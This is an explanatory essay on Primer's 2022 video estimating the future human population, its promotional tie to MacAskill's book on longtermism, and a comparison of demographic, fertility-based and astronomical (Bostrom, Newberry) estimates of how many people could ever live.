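# The 2022 video "How many people might ever exist, calculated" and its estimate of the future population

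## Who made the video, and why

*How many people might ever exist, calculated* is a short animated video that estimates how many people could ever live. Justin Helps, who runs the YouTube channel Primer, released it on 16 August 2022. On the same day, the philosopher William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Helps made the video to promote the book.

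The video could easily be mistaken for the work of Rational Animations, a different channel that also makes animated explainers and also worked with MacAskill's foundation. Rational Animations released its own film about the book on the same day. It had already made another film about longtermism, which gave a far larger estimate of the number of future people.

### Primer and the Forethought Foundation

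Helps has a degree in physics and a master's in materials science from the University of Minnesota, and he then worked for four and a half years at Khan Academy, the free online school. The podcast host Liron Shapira gives this background in an April 2026 interview, *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*. By then Primer had nearly two million subscribers. The channel is known for simulations in which round cartoon "blobs" live, breed and die by a few simple rules, and the viewer watches what happens to the population. It has applied this method to epidemics, voting systems and the evolution of altruism. Its last release before this video was *How To Catch A Cheater With Math*, in June 2022. A calculation about births and deaths suited the channel well enough, but a tie-in with a book of moral philosophy was more of a departure.

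The ideas were not new to Helps, though. Under a video from December 2020, he had pointed viewers to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning where many people first come across arguments about the dangers of AI. He told Shapira that he had been reading such arguments for about ten years, including *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made some of the largest estimates of future lives. In a more recent film of his own about AI, Helps put the chance that AI brings humanity to ruin at 5 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2100.

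That later film also contains a population calculation. Helps imagines himself as a mind running on a computer. He mostly plays video games, saves 5 percent of his income and buys a copy of himself whenever he can afford one. The copies do the same. Within a couple of decades they account for more of the world economy than everyone else combined, and in the end, as he put it to Shapira, he is "the equivalent of 100 quadrillion people" and wants everyone else's land. In 2022 he had presented a huge future population as a reason to care about the future, but in this film it threatens everyone else because it is made up of his copies.

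Helps disclosed in the 2022 video's description that he had made it in partnership with the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, and that MacAskill was the foundation's director. He wrote that the foundation wanted MacAskill's book to reach more people and that he was "very aligned with that goal". Viewers could use the code PRIMER50 to buy the book at half price on Bookshop.org, with the sale going to local independent bookstores. MacAskill was giving out different shop links in different media at the time, because spreading sales over several booksellers helps a book get onto bestseller lists. The PRIMER50 code fits that pattern, although the only reason Helps gave for it was the benefit to bookstores.

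The video was part of a larger publicity effort. *What We Owe The Future April EA pre order campaign*, a page aimed at sympathetic readers, offered people who ordered early a chance to meet MacAskill over Zoom. It gives the release dates as 16 August in the United States and 1 September in Britain, so the launch day in question is the American one. The foundation also used animators other than Primer. The credits in Motionographer's *The Most Important Century* list it and TED-Ed, the educational arm of the TED talks, as the client for a studio's work on three films about longtermism.

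Helps mentions no fee and does not say whether anyone at the foundation checked his script or figures. I would therefore treat the video as promotion by someone who agreed with what he was promoting. I would not dismiss the arithmetic for that reason, since Helps linked his sources and anyone can redo the sums. The partnership is more relevant to the choice of question, because someone selling a book about the importance of future people has a reason to begin with how many of them there could be.

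### The other videos of launch day

MacAskill announced his book's release on the EA Forum (2022), the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Within about seven hours that day, users shared four videos on the book or its themes, and Primer's was the third. Ezra Newman's post linking to it received 12 points and no comments, while MacAskill's announcement received 293 points and 68 comments.

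The last of the four videos to be released, *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?*, had by far the biggest audience, passing a million views that same day. It was made by Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio. The forum user who shared it described it as a partnership with MacAskill, and it ended with an advertisement for the book. It was about whether humanity could recover from a collapse, so it has little to do with counting future people. But two months earlier the studio had released *The Last Human*, which invited viewers to think about how many people could live in the future. The Primer video could also be confused with that film, which was discussed in a forum thread from late June, *Kurzgesagt* (2022).

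The video most similar in content was also the smallest production. Jeroen Willems, who makes the channel A Happier World, released *Should We Help Future People?* as the first part of a series on the book. He used one grain of sand to represent ten million people and compared the numbers of living, dead and unborn people. His estimate of future births came from Our World in Data, a research site that was also one of Helps's sources. The book inspired Willems, and he offered viewers a 10 percent discount on it. He mentions no partnership with MacAskill or the foundation.

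Rational Animations had posted first that day, shortly after one o'clock, and its link to the foundation is as well documented as Primer's. The channel's writer says that the Forethought Foundation approached him, asked for a video to go with the launch and let him read the book in advance. The forum post was titled "We can make the future a million years from now go better". The YouTube title was a question, which is preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the description, *Can we make the future a million years from now go better?*

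This was the channel's second film on longtermism. A co-founder who goes by the pseudonym Writer explains in *Introducing Rational Animations* (2021) that he and his girlfriend started the channel in February 2021 to spread ideas about rationality and effective altruism. *An animated introduction to longtermism (feat. Robert Miles)* was one of its earliest productions, narrated by Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The script begins with strong longtermism, the claim that in a wide class of decisions the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. It then turns to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". The film's headline number, 10^23 humans living around the stars of our supercluster of galaxies, is Bostrom's. Primer's video has a different maker and, judging by its source list, a different method.

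The August 2022 film partly corrected the introduction. In the most popular comment under the introduction, a viewer had objected that the world is too chaotic for anyone to tell what an action will do in a million years. Rational Animations called this reasonable and conceded that a potentially vast future "is not in itself enough" to make concern for it a priority, because people also have to be able to change that future for the better in ways they can foresee. It spends most of the new film arguing that they can. One example is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 put £1,000 each into funds for Boston and Philadelphia that were to run for two hundred years. By 1990 they had grown to $5 million and $2.3 million. Another is replacing fossil fuels with clean energy, which saves lives now and would leave some coal in the ground for survivors of a catastrophe who had to rebuild industry.

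### The second of three claims

The concession follows the structure of MacAskill's own case, which rests on three claims: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can improve those future lives. The philosopher Krister Bykvist lists these claims in a review that shares the title of MacAskill's book, *What We Owe The Future*. He calls them innocent-looking, which is true of each claim taken separately.

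The first is a moral claim, that a person's life matters just as much if it is lived later. The second is about what could happen to the human population. The third is practical. MacAskill thought it needed the most defence, and he wrote chapters 2 to 7 mainly for readers who find it crazy to think that anyone can improve the long-term future. All three have to hold, because the number of future people would not affect what we should do if those people did not count or if nobody could predictably help them.

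Primer's video belongs under the second claim, where the important word is "could". An estimate of this sort counts the lives that people could live under stated assumptions about how long humanity lasts and how many people are alive at a time. For example, someone can calculate how many people would be born if humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species without forecasting that it will. A demographer who projects the population of 2100, by contrast, is trying to forecast the actual number.

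The size of the estimate needed depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. MacAskill describes the book as a defence of weak longtermism, the view that the long-term future is one key priority among others. A fairly modest estimate may be enough to support that view. Rational Animations, following the book, takes a million years as the typical lifespan of a mammal species and concludes that, on this assumption, future generations would outnumber the present one by a thousand to one. Strong longtermism requires a larger estimate because it ranks effects on the far future above nearly everything else. *An animated introduction to longtermism (feat. Robert Miles)* derives it directly from an "astronomically large number of lives". Like MacAskill, Primer was presumably asking its audience to accept the weaker view.

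An estimate of the future population is also more relevant to MacAskill's case for ensuring survival than to his case for improving the quality of future life. He proposes two ways to improve the long-term future, which EA Forum's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) sets out with page references. One is to prevent permanent catastrophes so that civilisation survives, and the other is to change its course so that life goes better while it lasts. In MacAskill's terms, the first adds to the quantity of future life and the second to its quality. Counting potential lives gives a measure of what would be lost if humanity went extinct, but it doesn't show whether those lives would be worth living.

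### The four sources

Primer links to four pages below the video, three of them from Our World in Data. In the first, an article on longtermism, Our World in Data asks how many people will be born in the future, answers "We don't know", and then works through a scenario in which 100 trillion people live over the next 800,000 years. The second is *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, in which the Population Reference Bureau, an American demographic organisation, estimates past births. The bureau first made that estimate in 1995 and calls the exercise "part science and part art". The third is a 2022 update on world population. The fourth is a chart that plots the number of children per woman in each country against the Human Development Index, a United Nations score that combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

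Simply multiplying years by births would not require the chart, so its presence suggests that Helps addressed the obvious objection that people have fewer children as countries grow richer, and that a population that stays below replacement fertility (about 2.1 children per woman) shrinks instead of remaining at its present size for hundreds of thousands of years.

The four pages Primer links to cover births, fertility and how long a species might last, and none is by Bostrom. Helps had read *Superintelligence* years before, so he probably knew of much larger estimates, but there was a case for leaving them out of a popular video. When Rational Animations released its introduction, one reader on the EA Forum objected that much smaller figures would make the same point and that fewer viewers would take them for hyperbole. The channel's writer disagreed, replying that you should be as little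 boring as you can on YouTube, and an earlier draft of his script had even included emulations, which are human minds copied into computers.

The video has no transcript, so its calculation has to be reconstructed from these four pages. They show what Helps based it on, but not which total he settled on or how uncertain he was about it.

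## Estimates from births and survival on Earth

Any estimate of future births on Earth depends on how long humanity survives, how many people are alive at a time and how long they live. Writers on longtermism usually compare the result with the number of people born so far, which demographers estimate in a similar way.

### Past births

In the Population Reference Bureau (PRB) article that Helps linked to, Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Almost nobody counted births until recently, so Kaneda and Haub multiply assumed populations by assumed birth rates. They choose a series of dates, assign a world population to each, and assume a constant growth rate between them. From 8000 BCE to 1 CE, for example, they have the population growing from 5 million to 300 million. The average is 72 million people over 8,000 years, or 576 billion years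 of life. They assume 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, which gives 46 billion births for this period.

Kaneda and Haub start with two people in 190,000 BCE, only to simplify the calculation. The starting date makes little difference because so few people lived in the early millennia. The birth rate matters much more. They chose 80 per 1,000 because they think life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of history, and the species would have died out with a lower birth rate.

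Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a recount for a website that samples lives from across history, disputes this. Its author found no documented population whose lives were so short for long. Census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest a life expectancy of 20 to 25 years. If farming peoples lived 24 years on average, their birth rate was about 42 per 1,000, and the total is 66 billion, with a range of roughly 54 to 83 billion. The criticism seems fair, since Kaneda and Haub's only evidence for such short lives is an estimate for Iron Age France. They suspect, however, that their total is too low, if anything.

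Other estimates vary about as much. Haub's first estimate for the PRB, in 1995, was 105 billion. Other researchers had estimated 81 billion in 1960 and 55 billion in 1983. These figures were lower partly because researchers then thought that modern humans had appeared much later. *Scientific American* has compared two methods using Haub's figures from 2011. Assuming constant growth between dates gives 93 billion births. Averaging the populations at the start and end of each period, as some German school pupils did, gives more than 140 billion. This average is too high when a population grows over a long period. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, it gives 152 million people, compared with 72 million under constant growth.

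The past total is therefore between about 50 and 150 billion. That is precise enough to compare with trillions of future births, but the uncertainty matters more when the estimate of future births is small.

### From years to births

For the future, the calculation is short:

future births = (years remaining ÷ life expectancy) × population

A population of constant size replaces itself once per lifetime, so dividing the remaining years by life expectancy gives the number of replacements. In Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022), the longtermism article among Helps's links, Max Roser assumes 800,000 more years, a life expectancy of 88 and a population of 11 billion. Dividing 800,000 by 88 gives about 9,091 replacements, and multiplying by 11 billion gives 100 trillion births. Roser took the population from the UN's 2019 projections, in which growth almost stopped by 2100, at 10.9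 billion. His life expectancy is higher than the UN's projected world average for 2100, 82 years, but lower than its projections for the healthiest countries.

In *The Last Human*, Kurzgesagt reaches 100 trillion people more directly, by multiplying 800,000 years by 125 million births a year. This does not independently confirm Roser's estimate, because both he and Kurzgesagt started from the same UN projections, and his 11 billion people divided by 88 years is also 125 million births a year.

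The total rises in proportion to the population and the time remaining. If the population is a billion instead of 11 billion, Roser's total drops to 9.1 trillion. Longer lives also lower the total. If people lived for 176 years, there would be half as many births, even with the same number of people alive at any moment. Counting births therefore understates a future of long lives, and years of life would be a better measure of how much living is to come.

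Time makes by far the biggest difference. Earth could stay habitable for a thousand times as long as Roser's 800,000 years, but nobody expects it to hold a thousand times as many people. MacAskill's book assumes a population of 10 billion for 500 million years. He counts in centuries, in effect giving each person a hundred years, and gets 50 quadrillion births (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by 15 zeros).

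| Case | Years remaining | People alive at a time | Future births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mammal species, small population (Our World in Data) | 800,000 | 1 billion | 9.1 trillion |
| Typical mammal species (Our World in Data) | 800,000 | 11 billion | 100 trillion |
| As long as *Homo erectus* (Our World in Data) | 1.5 million | 11 billion | 188 trillion |
| Longest-lived mammal species (Kurzgesagt) | 9.75 million | 11 billion | 1.2 quadrillion |
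| Habitable Earth (MacAskill) | 500 million | 10 billion | 50 quadrillion |
| Habitable Earth (Our World in Data) | 1 billion | 11 billion | 125 quadrillion |
| Remaining life of the Sun (Our World in Data) | 5 billion | 11 billion | 625 quadrillion |

The last row goes beyond life on Earth, since the planet will become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out, though how long before is uncertain. As the Sun brightens, rocks weather faster and draw carbon dioxide out of the air, until most trees and many food crops can no longer photosynthesise. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill cites estimates of when this will happen that range from 100 million years, in a 1982 paper, to 800 million or more in later work. Other researchers estimate that Earth will become too hot for the human body in about 1.3 billion years. MacAskill chose 500 million to be cautious.

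### The lifespan of a mammal species

The figure of a million years for a typical mammal species comes from the fossil record, which palaeontologists use to estimate how often species go extinct. The average lifespan is the inverse of that rate. Kurzgesagt cites rates from 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which imply average lifespans from 2.5 million years down to about 560,000. Roser found lifespans of 0.6 and 1.7 million years in the literature and followed the philosopher Toby Ord in using a million as a rough midpoint. He then subtracted the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has already existed.

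The same comparison can give a much shorter future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) write in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that we would have a little over 200,000 years left if we lasted as long as a typical mammal species, citing the paper behind the lower end of Roser's range. In Roser's formula, 200,000 years gives 25 trillion births, a quarter of his total. Subtracting the years we have already existed may not be right, however. It makes sense if species grow old as animals do, but if the risk of extinction is constant, a species that has lasted 200,000 years can still expect a full average lifespan ahead of it.

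A more basic problem is that people are not much like other mammals. Roser points out that no other species has been able to destroy itself with nuclear weapons, or to look for asteroids and perhaps deflect them. These differences suggest that humanity is likely to last either much less than a million years or much more. If so, the lifespan of a typical mammal species is a poor guide to ours. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the future population would be large even if humans were no better at surviving than other mammals.

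### A thousand to one, or ten thousand?

On the figures above, the thousand-to-one ratio in Rational Animations' launch-day film is too low by a factor of ten or more. Roser's 100 trillion is about 12,600 times the 7.95 billion people alive in 2022. In his book, MacAskill uses the same mammalian lifespan and estimates that 80 trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for every person alive now. He doesn't show the calculation, but a population of 8 billion with today's life expectancy of 73 would produce about 77 trillion people over the remaining 700,000 years.

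The lower ratio probably comes from an estimate that assumes a much smaller population. The Daily Eudemon's *The New Moral Mathematics* says that a million more years at a tenth of today's population would add 8 trillion people, a thousand for each person now alive. MacAskill uses the same tenth in an endnote. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, he also spoke of about 1,000 future people for every living person, "on that low estimate". Rational Animations seems to have kept the ratio but left out the assumption of a smaller population. The mistake makes the future population seem smaller, which weakens the film's argument.

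### When each generation is smaller than the last

All of these totals depend on the population staying roughly the same size for hundreds of thousands of years. Kurzgesagt admits in its notes that stable birth rates are "pretty unlikely" but assumes them to keep the thought experiment simple. Roser also allows that the population might decline. The fertility chart that Helps linked to raises the same problem, which is serious because fertility even slightly below replacement would greatly reduce the total.

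About 140 million babies are born each year, or 4.2 billion in a generation of 30 years. At replacement fertility every later generation is just as large. Nearly 27,000 generations fit into 800,000 years, so the total is about 112 trillion births. Now suppose that fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. This is about 80 percent of replacement, so each generation is 80 percent as large as the one before (in billions):

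4.2 + 3.4 + 2.7 + 2.2 + 1.7 + … = 4.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 21

The series is infinite, but it never adds up to more than 21 billion births. Almost 90 percent of them happen in the first 300 years, so the total hardly changes whether humanity then survives for a thousand years or a billion.

If fertility stays at 99 percent of replacement, future births total only 420 billion. At 101 percent, the total grows without limit and the planet eventually runs out of room. A constant population requires something to keep bringing fertility back to replacement whenever it drifts, so it is a less cautious assumption than its position halfway between growth and decline may suggest.

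Current projections don't show this happening. In July 2024 the UN projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *World Population Prospects 2024* gave an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak, of about 9 billion around 2056, and think global fertility is probably below the replacement rate already.

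Projections beyond 2100 differ far more. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the Austrian research institute IIASA, describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In his central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population in 2300 is 4.2 billion, 58 percent lower than in 2100. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. None of these projections supports using 11 billion as a permanent figure.

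### Three stick figures

In *With a Whimper*, the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears (2023) apply this kind of projection to MacAskill's argument. His book illustrates the future with stick figures, each standing for ten billion people, and the complete picture would need five million of them. Geruso and Spears calculate that three figures would be enough if the whole world settled at the American fertility rate.

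*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) contains the full calculation. They follow each age group in each country in five-year steps, using the UN's central projection until 2100. After that, they let every country's fertility move gradually to a common level and life expectancy rise to 100. The exact fertility level makes little difference to the total if it is below replacement. At 1.2, 1.66 or 1.8, total births never get much beyond 150 billion, of which 120 billion have already happened. They estimate 26 billion future births, close to the 21 billion from the simple series. This puts four-fifths of all births in the past, a claim Spears and Geruso repeated in their 2025 book *After the Spike*, which Chappell (2025) quotes. The fraction depends on Kaneda and Haub's count of past births. If that count were 66 billion, the fraction would be nearer 70 percent.

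These are conditional projections, and Geruso and Spears say there is "something silly" about following the curve down forever. But they think low fertility could easily last for centuries. They looked at 27 countries with good records where women's average number of children over a lifetime had fallen below 1.9, and it had not since risen above 2 in any of them. A later paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026), adds that payments and other incentives to have children can raise births in a given year without much changing how many children women have in the end.

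Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that fertility does not correct itself. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". Couples decide how many children they want without trying to keep the world's population steady.

A better reply is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will make up a growing share of the population. Geruso and Spears object that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, and that many children leave the group or abandon its customs. They also cite a simulation in which such a group took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is less than a thousandth of Roser's 800,000 years. The record of 27 countries is also short by comparison, covering only women born since 1950. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation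 Bomb*, complains that the 2025 book dismisses the possibility that later generations will want something different. That possibility is hard to rule out over thousands of generations.

Even if fertility recovered late, the number of future births would still be very large. Spears and colleagues find that if fertility starts to return to replacement in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If the return starts in 2175, it settles at between 2 and 4 billion. By Roser's formula, a population of 8 billion would produce 73 trillion births over 800,000 years, and a population of 2 billion would produce 18 trillion. The fifty-year delay could therefore reduce births by about three quarters, but 18 trillion is still about 700 times 26 billion. Even with only a one in ten chance of settling at 2 billion, and otherwise only 26 billion more births, the expected number would be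 about 1.8 trillion.

Low fertility therefore lowers the estimate most if it leads to extinction or a collapse from which people never recover. Geruso and Spears worry about this because a disaster could more easily wipe out a small population, which would also have fewer scientists and less scope for specialised work, and so might be unable to sustain a modern economy. They say only that this "might" happen, which seems about right, because nobody has observed a technologically advanced world of a few hundred million people.

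### What one death costs

Some effective altruists have used fertility to argue that extinction is not so much worse than a single death. Suppose 10^35 people could live in the future, a number that depends on settling space, and about 10^10 are alive now. If nobody has extra children to make up for a death, each death prevents an average of 10^25 descendants from being born, so extinction is only 10^10 times as bad as one death.

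The population would probably recover from one death, because resources determine its size and other families would fill the gap. But even someone who is 99 percent sure of this must allow a 1 percent chance that the 10^25 descendants are lost. The expected loss from one death is then 10^23 lives, which makes extinction 10^12 times as bad as one death.

The flaw in the argument is that it assumes a future of 10^35 people in both cases. Critics pointed out that if low birth rates, rather than resources, limit the population, the future will be far smaller than that. In the shrinking series, each generation is 80 percent as large as the last, so a person accounts on average for 0.8 people in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after and four across all later generations. One early death then means the loss of about five lives, including the person who dies, while extinction removes the 8 billion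 people alive today and the 26 billion or so who would have followed. Extinction is still several billion times as bad as one death, much as in the original argument, but the number of lives lost is about 10^10 instead of 10^35.

Critics also replied that low fertility need not last. If even a small population survives until resources are abundant, and some of its members want large families, their descendants could become as numerous as those resources allow.

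## Estimates from stars and computing power

The number of people that available resources could support depends above all on whether humanity stays on Earth. If it leaves, birth rates and the lifespans of mammals don't help much in estimating that number. The usual method is then to count the stars people could reach and estimate how many lives each star's energy could support. Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates of this kind, in three sets between 2003 and 2014, with figures from 10^16 to 10^58. They differ so much partly because he changed his assumptions and partly because he was not always counting the same thing.

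### Ten billion people per star

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, so a delay leaves less energy for the people who eventually arrive. Another paper had put the loss at 10^46 or more lives per century. Bostrom thought this estimate was far too high because it assumed that a civilisation could make productive use of everything the universe loses as it runs down, which no known technology comes close to doing.

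His most cautious estimate assumes ordinary human bodies. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposes that an average star could support 10^10 people:

10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people

This is the number of people who could be alive at one time. A hundred years is about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so if everyone lived for a century, about 32 trillion (3.2 × 10^13) lives would begin and end in the supercluster every second. The version of the paper on Bostrom's website gives "over ten trillion", while Rational Animations' first film on longtermism attributes 100 trillion to him. The figures differ only by rounding, because 32 trillion is about halfway between 10^13 and 10^14 on a logarithmic scale. The film may have followed an earlier wording.

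Bostrom gives no argument for ten billion people per star. The film calls the number low because Earth alone already has almost 8 billion, but Earth is unusually habitable, and most stars may have nothing like it. A better argument for the number is that the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so people who could build habitats in space would have plenty.

The video took all its population figures from this biological case and also used Bostrom's comparison of safety with speed. It left the question of whether people could ever settle other stars to a later video, and one viewer objected on a forum that the whole argument depended on the answer.

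Others thought the numbers made the film less engaging. One viewer, who had explained longtermism to dozens of people, reported that most accepted such figures but a few seemed to roll their eyes. He found long strings of zeroes boring compared with a picture of what the future could be like, and suggested using MacAskill's charts of past and future people instead. He would even have welcomed the simulated minds that the scriptwriter had cut, because they hint at a future that is good in unfamiliar ways. Another viewer thought the number looked invented because the zeroes piled up on screen without commas. These viewers were few and already knew the subject, so their impressions are weak evidence about the film's wider audience.

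### Minds run on computers

Bostrom's larger estimate in the 2003 paper counts digital minds instead of people with bodies. He uses an estimate that a civilisation could get 10^42 operations per second from a star, which assumes a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology. He uses 10^17 operations per second or less for a human mind, and he thinks that simulating convincing surroundings would add little. One star could therefore run 10^25 minds at once, and the supercluster could run 10^38. If each mind lives for 100 years, that is 10^38 lives per century, or about 3 × 10^28 per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

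A rough energy calculation makes the figure seem less extreme. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, which would give each of 10^25 minds 40 watts, about twice what a human brain uses. The computers therefore wouldn't need to be more efficient than brains, but someone would have to capture nearly all the light of 10 trillion stars.

The figure for the brain is much less certain. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second to get a similar requirement of 10^16 operations per second. According to the entry, 100 operations a second probably couldn't simulate a synapse faithfully, but brains probably also use their computing power inefficiently, and these errors would push the estimate in opposite directions. Even if a mind needed a million times as much computing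 power as Bostrom assumed, the supercluster could still run 10^32 minds, a billion times his biological population.

Digital minds make up almost all of the total in any estimate that includes them. In Bostrom's 2003 figures, there could be 10^15 of them for every biological person. Part of this gap arises because Bostrom gives the digital minds all of a star's energy, while ten billion people would use only a tiny fraction of it.

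### From one supercluster to the reachable universe

In his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom counted lives over the whole future instead of lives at one time or per century. He also extended the region from one supercluster to everything that spacecraft could reach before the expansion of the universe carried it out of range. He started with a modest case, in which Earth has a billion people at any given time for another billion years. If each person lives 100 years, this gives 10^16 lives.

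For humans in space, he assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. This gives 10^34 years of human life, or 10^32 lives of 100 years. For digital minds, he reused his earlier figures for stars and brains and got 10^54 years of simulated life, or 10^52 lives. Arbital also gives 10^54 years, using a method it calls "extreme handwaving".

The largest figures are in *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. There Bostrom imagines probes that land, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. How far they get depends on their speed, because the expansion of space keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the range as 10^18 to 10^20 stars. The lower figure corresponds roughly to probes travelling at half the speed of light and the upper one to probes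 at 99 percent of it. Bostrom then assumes that a tenth of the stars have, or could be given, a planet where a billion people live for a billion years, which is ten million centuries:

10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^35 lives

With 10^18 stars, the estimate would be 10^33 lives. The 2003 figure of 10^23 is a population, while the 2014 figure of 10^35 is a total over a billion years, so the change between them is not a trillionfold increase. If 10^23 people lived in the Virgo Supercluster throughout a billion years, there would be 10^30 lives, which makes the later estimate 100,000 times larger. Bostrom used ten million times as many stars in 2014, but he assumed that only a tenth of them were habitable and that each of those supported a tenth as many people.

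The digital estimate rose because Bostrom used a higher figure for the computing power available from each star. In 2014 he assumed that a civilisation would surround each star with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Its computers would run close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, the Sun's output would power about 10^47 such operations per second, 100,000 times his earlier figure. Over 10^20 stars, each shining for about 10^18 seconds, that makes 10^85 operations. He also raised the computing power needed for a mind to 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 operations for a century of life, which gives 10^58 lives.

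Better computers thus account for most of the millionfold rise since 2013. Each mind would run on about 0.004 watts, so the computers would have to be about 5,000 times as efficient as a brain. That is a much stronger assumption than the one in the 2003 paper.

| Estimate | What it counts | Region | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, biological | People alive at one time | Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 stars, 10 billion people each | 10^23 |
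| Bostrom 2003, digital | Simulated lives per century | Virgo Supercluster | 10^42 operations per second per star, 10^17 per mind | 10^38 |
| Bostrom 2013, Earth | Lives | Earth | 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10^16 |
| Bostrom 2013, biological | Years of life | Reachable universe | One star in 1,000 habitable | 10^34 |
| Bostrom 2013, digital | Years of simulated life | Reachable universe | Stars and brains as in 2003 | 10^54 |
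| Bostrom 2014, biological | Lives | Reachable universe | One star in 10 habitable | 10^35 |
| Bostrom 2014, digital | Simulated lives | Reachable universe | Computers near the Landauer limit | 10^58 |

Bostrom calls such figures lower bounds on what a technologically mature civilisation could support. The physical limit could be far higher if a civilisation waited until the universe was colder, when computing takes less energy, or used computers that avoid erasing information. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?*, a LessWrong post that reprints the passage from the book, cites a limit of about 10^120 operations, which the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived from the accelerating expansion of the universe. At Bostrom's 10^27 operations per life, this would allow 10^93 lives rather than 10^58, which suggests that physics constrains the answer only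 loosely.

Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilisations, and it might be lower if there are some. Another commenter on the LessWrong post points to the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" theory, in which fast-expanding civilisations are common enough that humanity would meet its neighbours long before it had settled every galaxy it could reach. Someone in the same discussion suggests, as a rough guess, dividing by 1,000. That would leave 10^55 lives, which makes little difference for most purposes. The theory matters more for judging how much would be lost if humanity went extinct. If aliens would eventually settle the stars that humans had left empty, those stars would still support lives, and the loss would be smaller than a count of human lives suggests.

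### From possible lives to expected lives

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) tries to estimate the expected number of future people, rather than the maximum, by weighting each possible future by its probability. Toby Newberry wrote the report for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and knew of no serious earlier attempt.

He considers four scenarios. If humanity stays on Earth, he expects at least the familiar 100 trillion lives. If it fills the Solar System, he multiplies an Earth population of 11 billion by two billion, because the Sun gives off two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. This gives about 2 × 10^19 people at a time. He assumes that they could last between a million and five billion years, with an average of 2.5 billion. Over those 25 million centuries, the total is 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27.

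He multiplies by the number of stars to get an estimate for the Milky Way, and by the number of galaxies for the "affectable universe", which is everything a civilisation starting from Earth could influence. Humanity could then survive until stars stop forming, about ten trillion years from now. He treats digital minds separately, assuming that each uses about as much energy as a human brain and that together they receive 1 percent of the available sunlight or starlight.

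| Scenario (Newberry) | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support only about 5,000 times as many digital minds as biological people, compared with Bostrom's 10^15. He assumes that biological people could also use the Sun's entire output, which removes most of the advantage that Bostrom's method gives to computers.

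Newberry warns that the report is a working draft and likely contains errors, and it contains at least one large one. On his assumptions, a hundred billion stars with 2 × 10^19 people each would support 2 × 10^30 people, but he gives the capacity of the Milky Way as 10^25. His biological totals for the galaxy and the affectable universe are therefore about 100,000 times too low.

The step from these totals to an average is simple. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that humanity fills the Solar System, and that otherwise it stays on Earth:

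0.999999 × 10^14 + 0.000001 × 10^27 ≈ 10^14 + 10^21

The average is about 10^21 lives, and the one-in-a-million scenario supplies 99.99999 percent of it. In almost every case, the actual number would be ten million times smaller than the average. Assumptions about fertility or the lifespan of mammals barely change the average, because they affect only the first term. The average is proportional to the chance of settling space, which nobody has a good way to measure.

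Newberry mainly argues that putting the chance close to zero would be overconfident. Spacecraft have already visited much of the Solar System, the Voyager probes have left it, and physicists have calculated that travel between galaxies is possible with known physics. This is reasonable evidence that machines can make the journeys. It is much weaker evidence for his scenarios, in which people fill the places they reach to capacity. Building homes for 20 quintillion people would be much harder than sending a probe past the planets. Still, one in a million is a very small chance, and it would take a strong argument to show that the true chance is lower.

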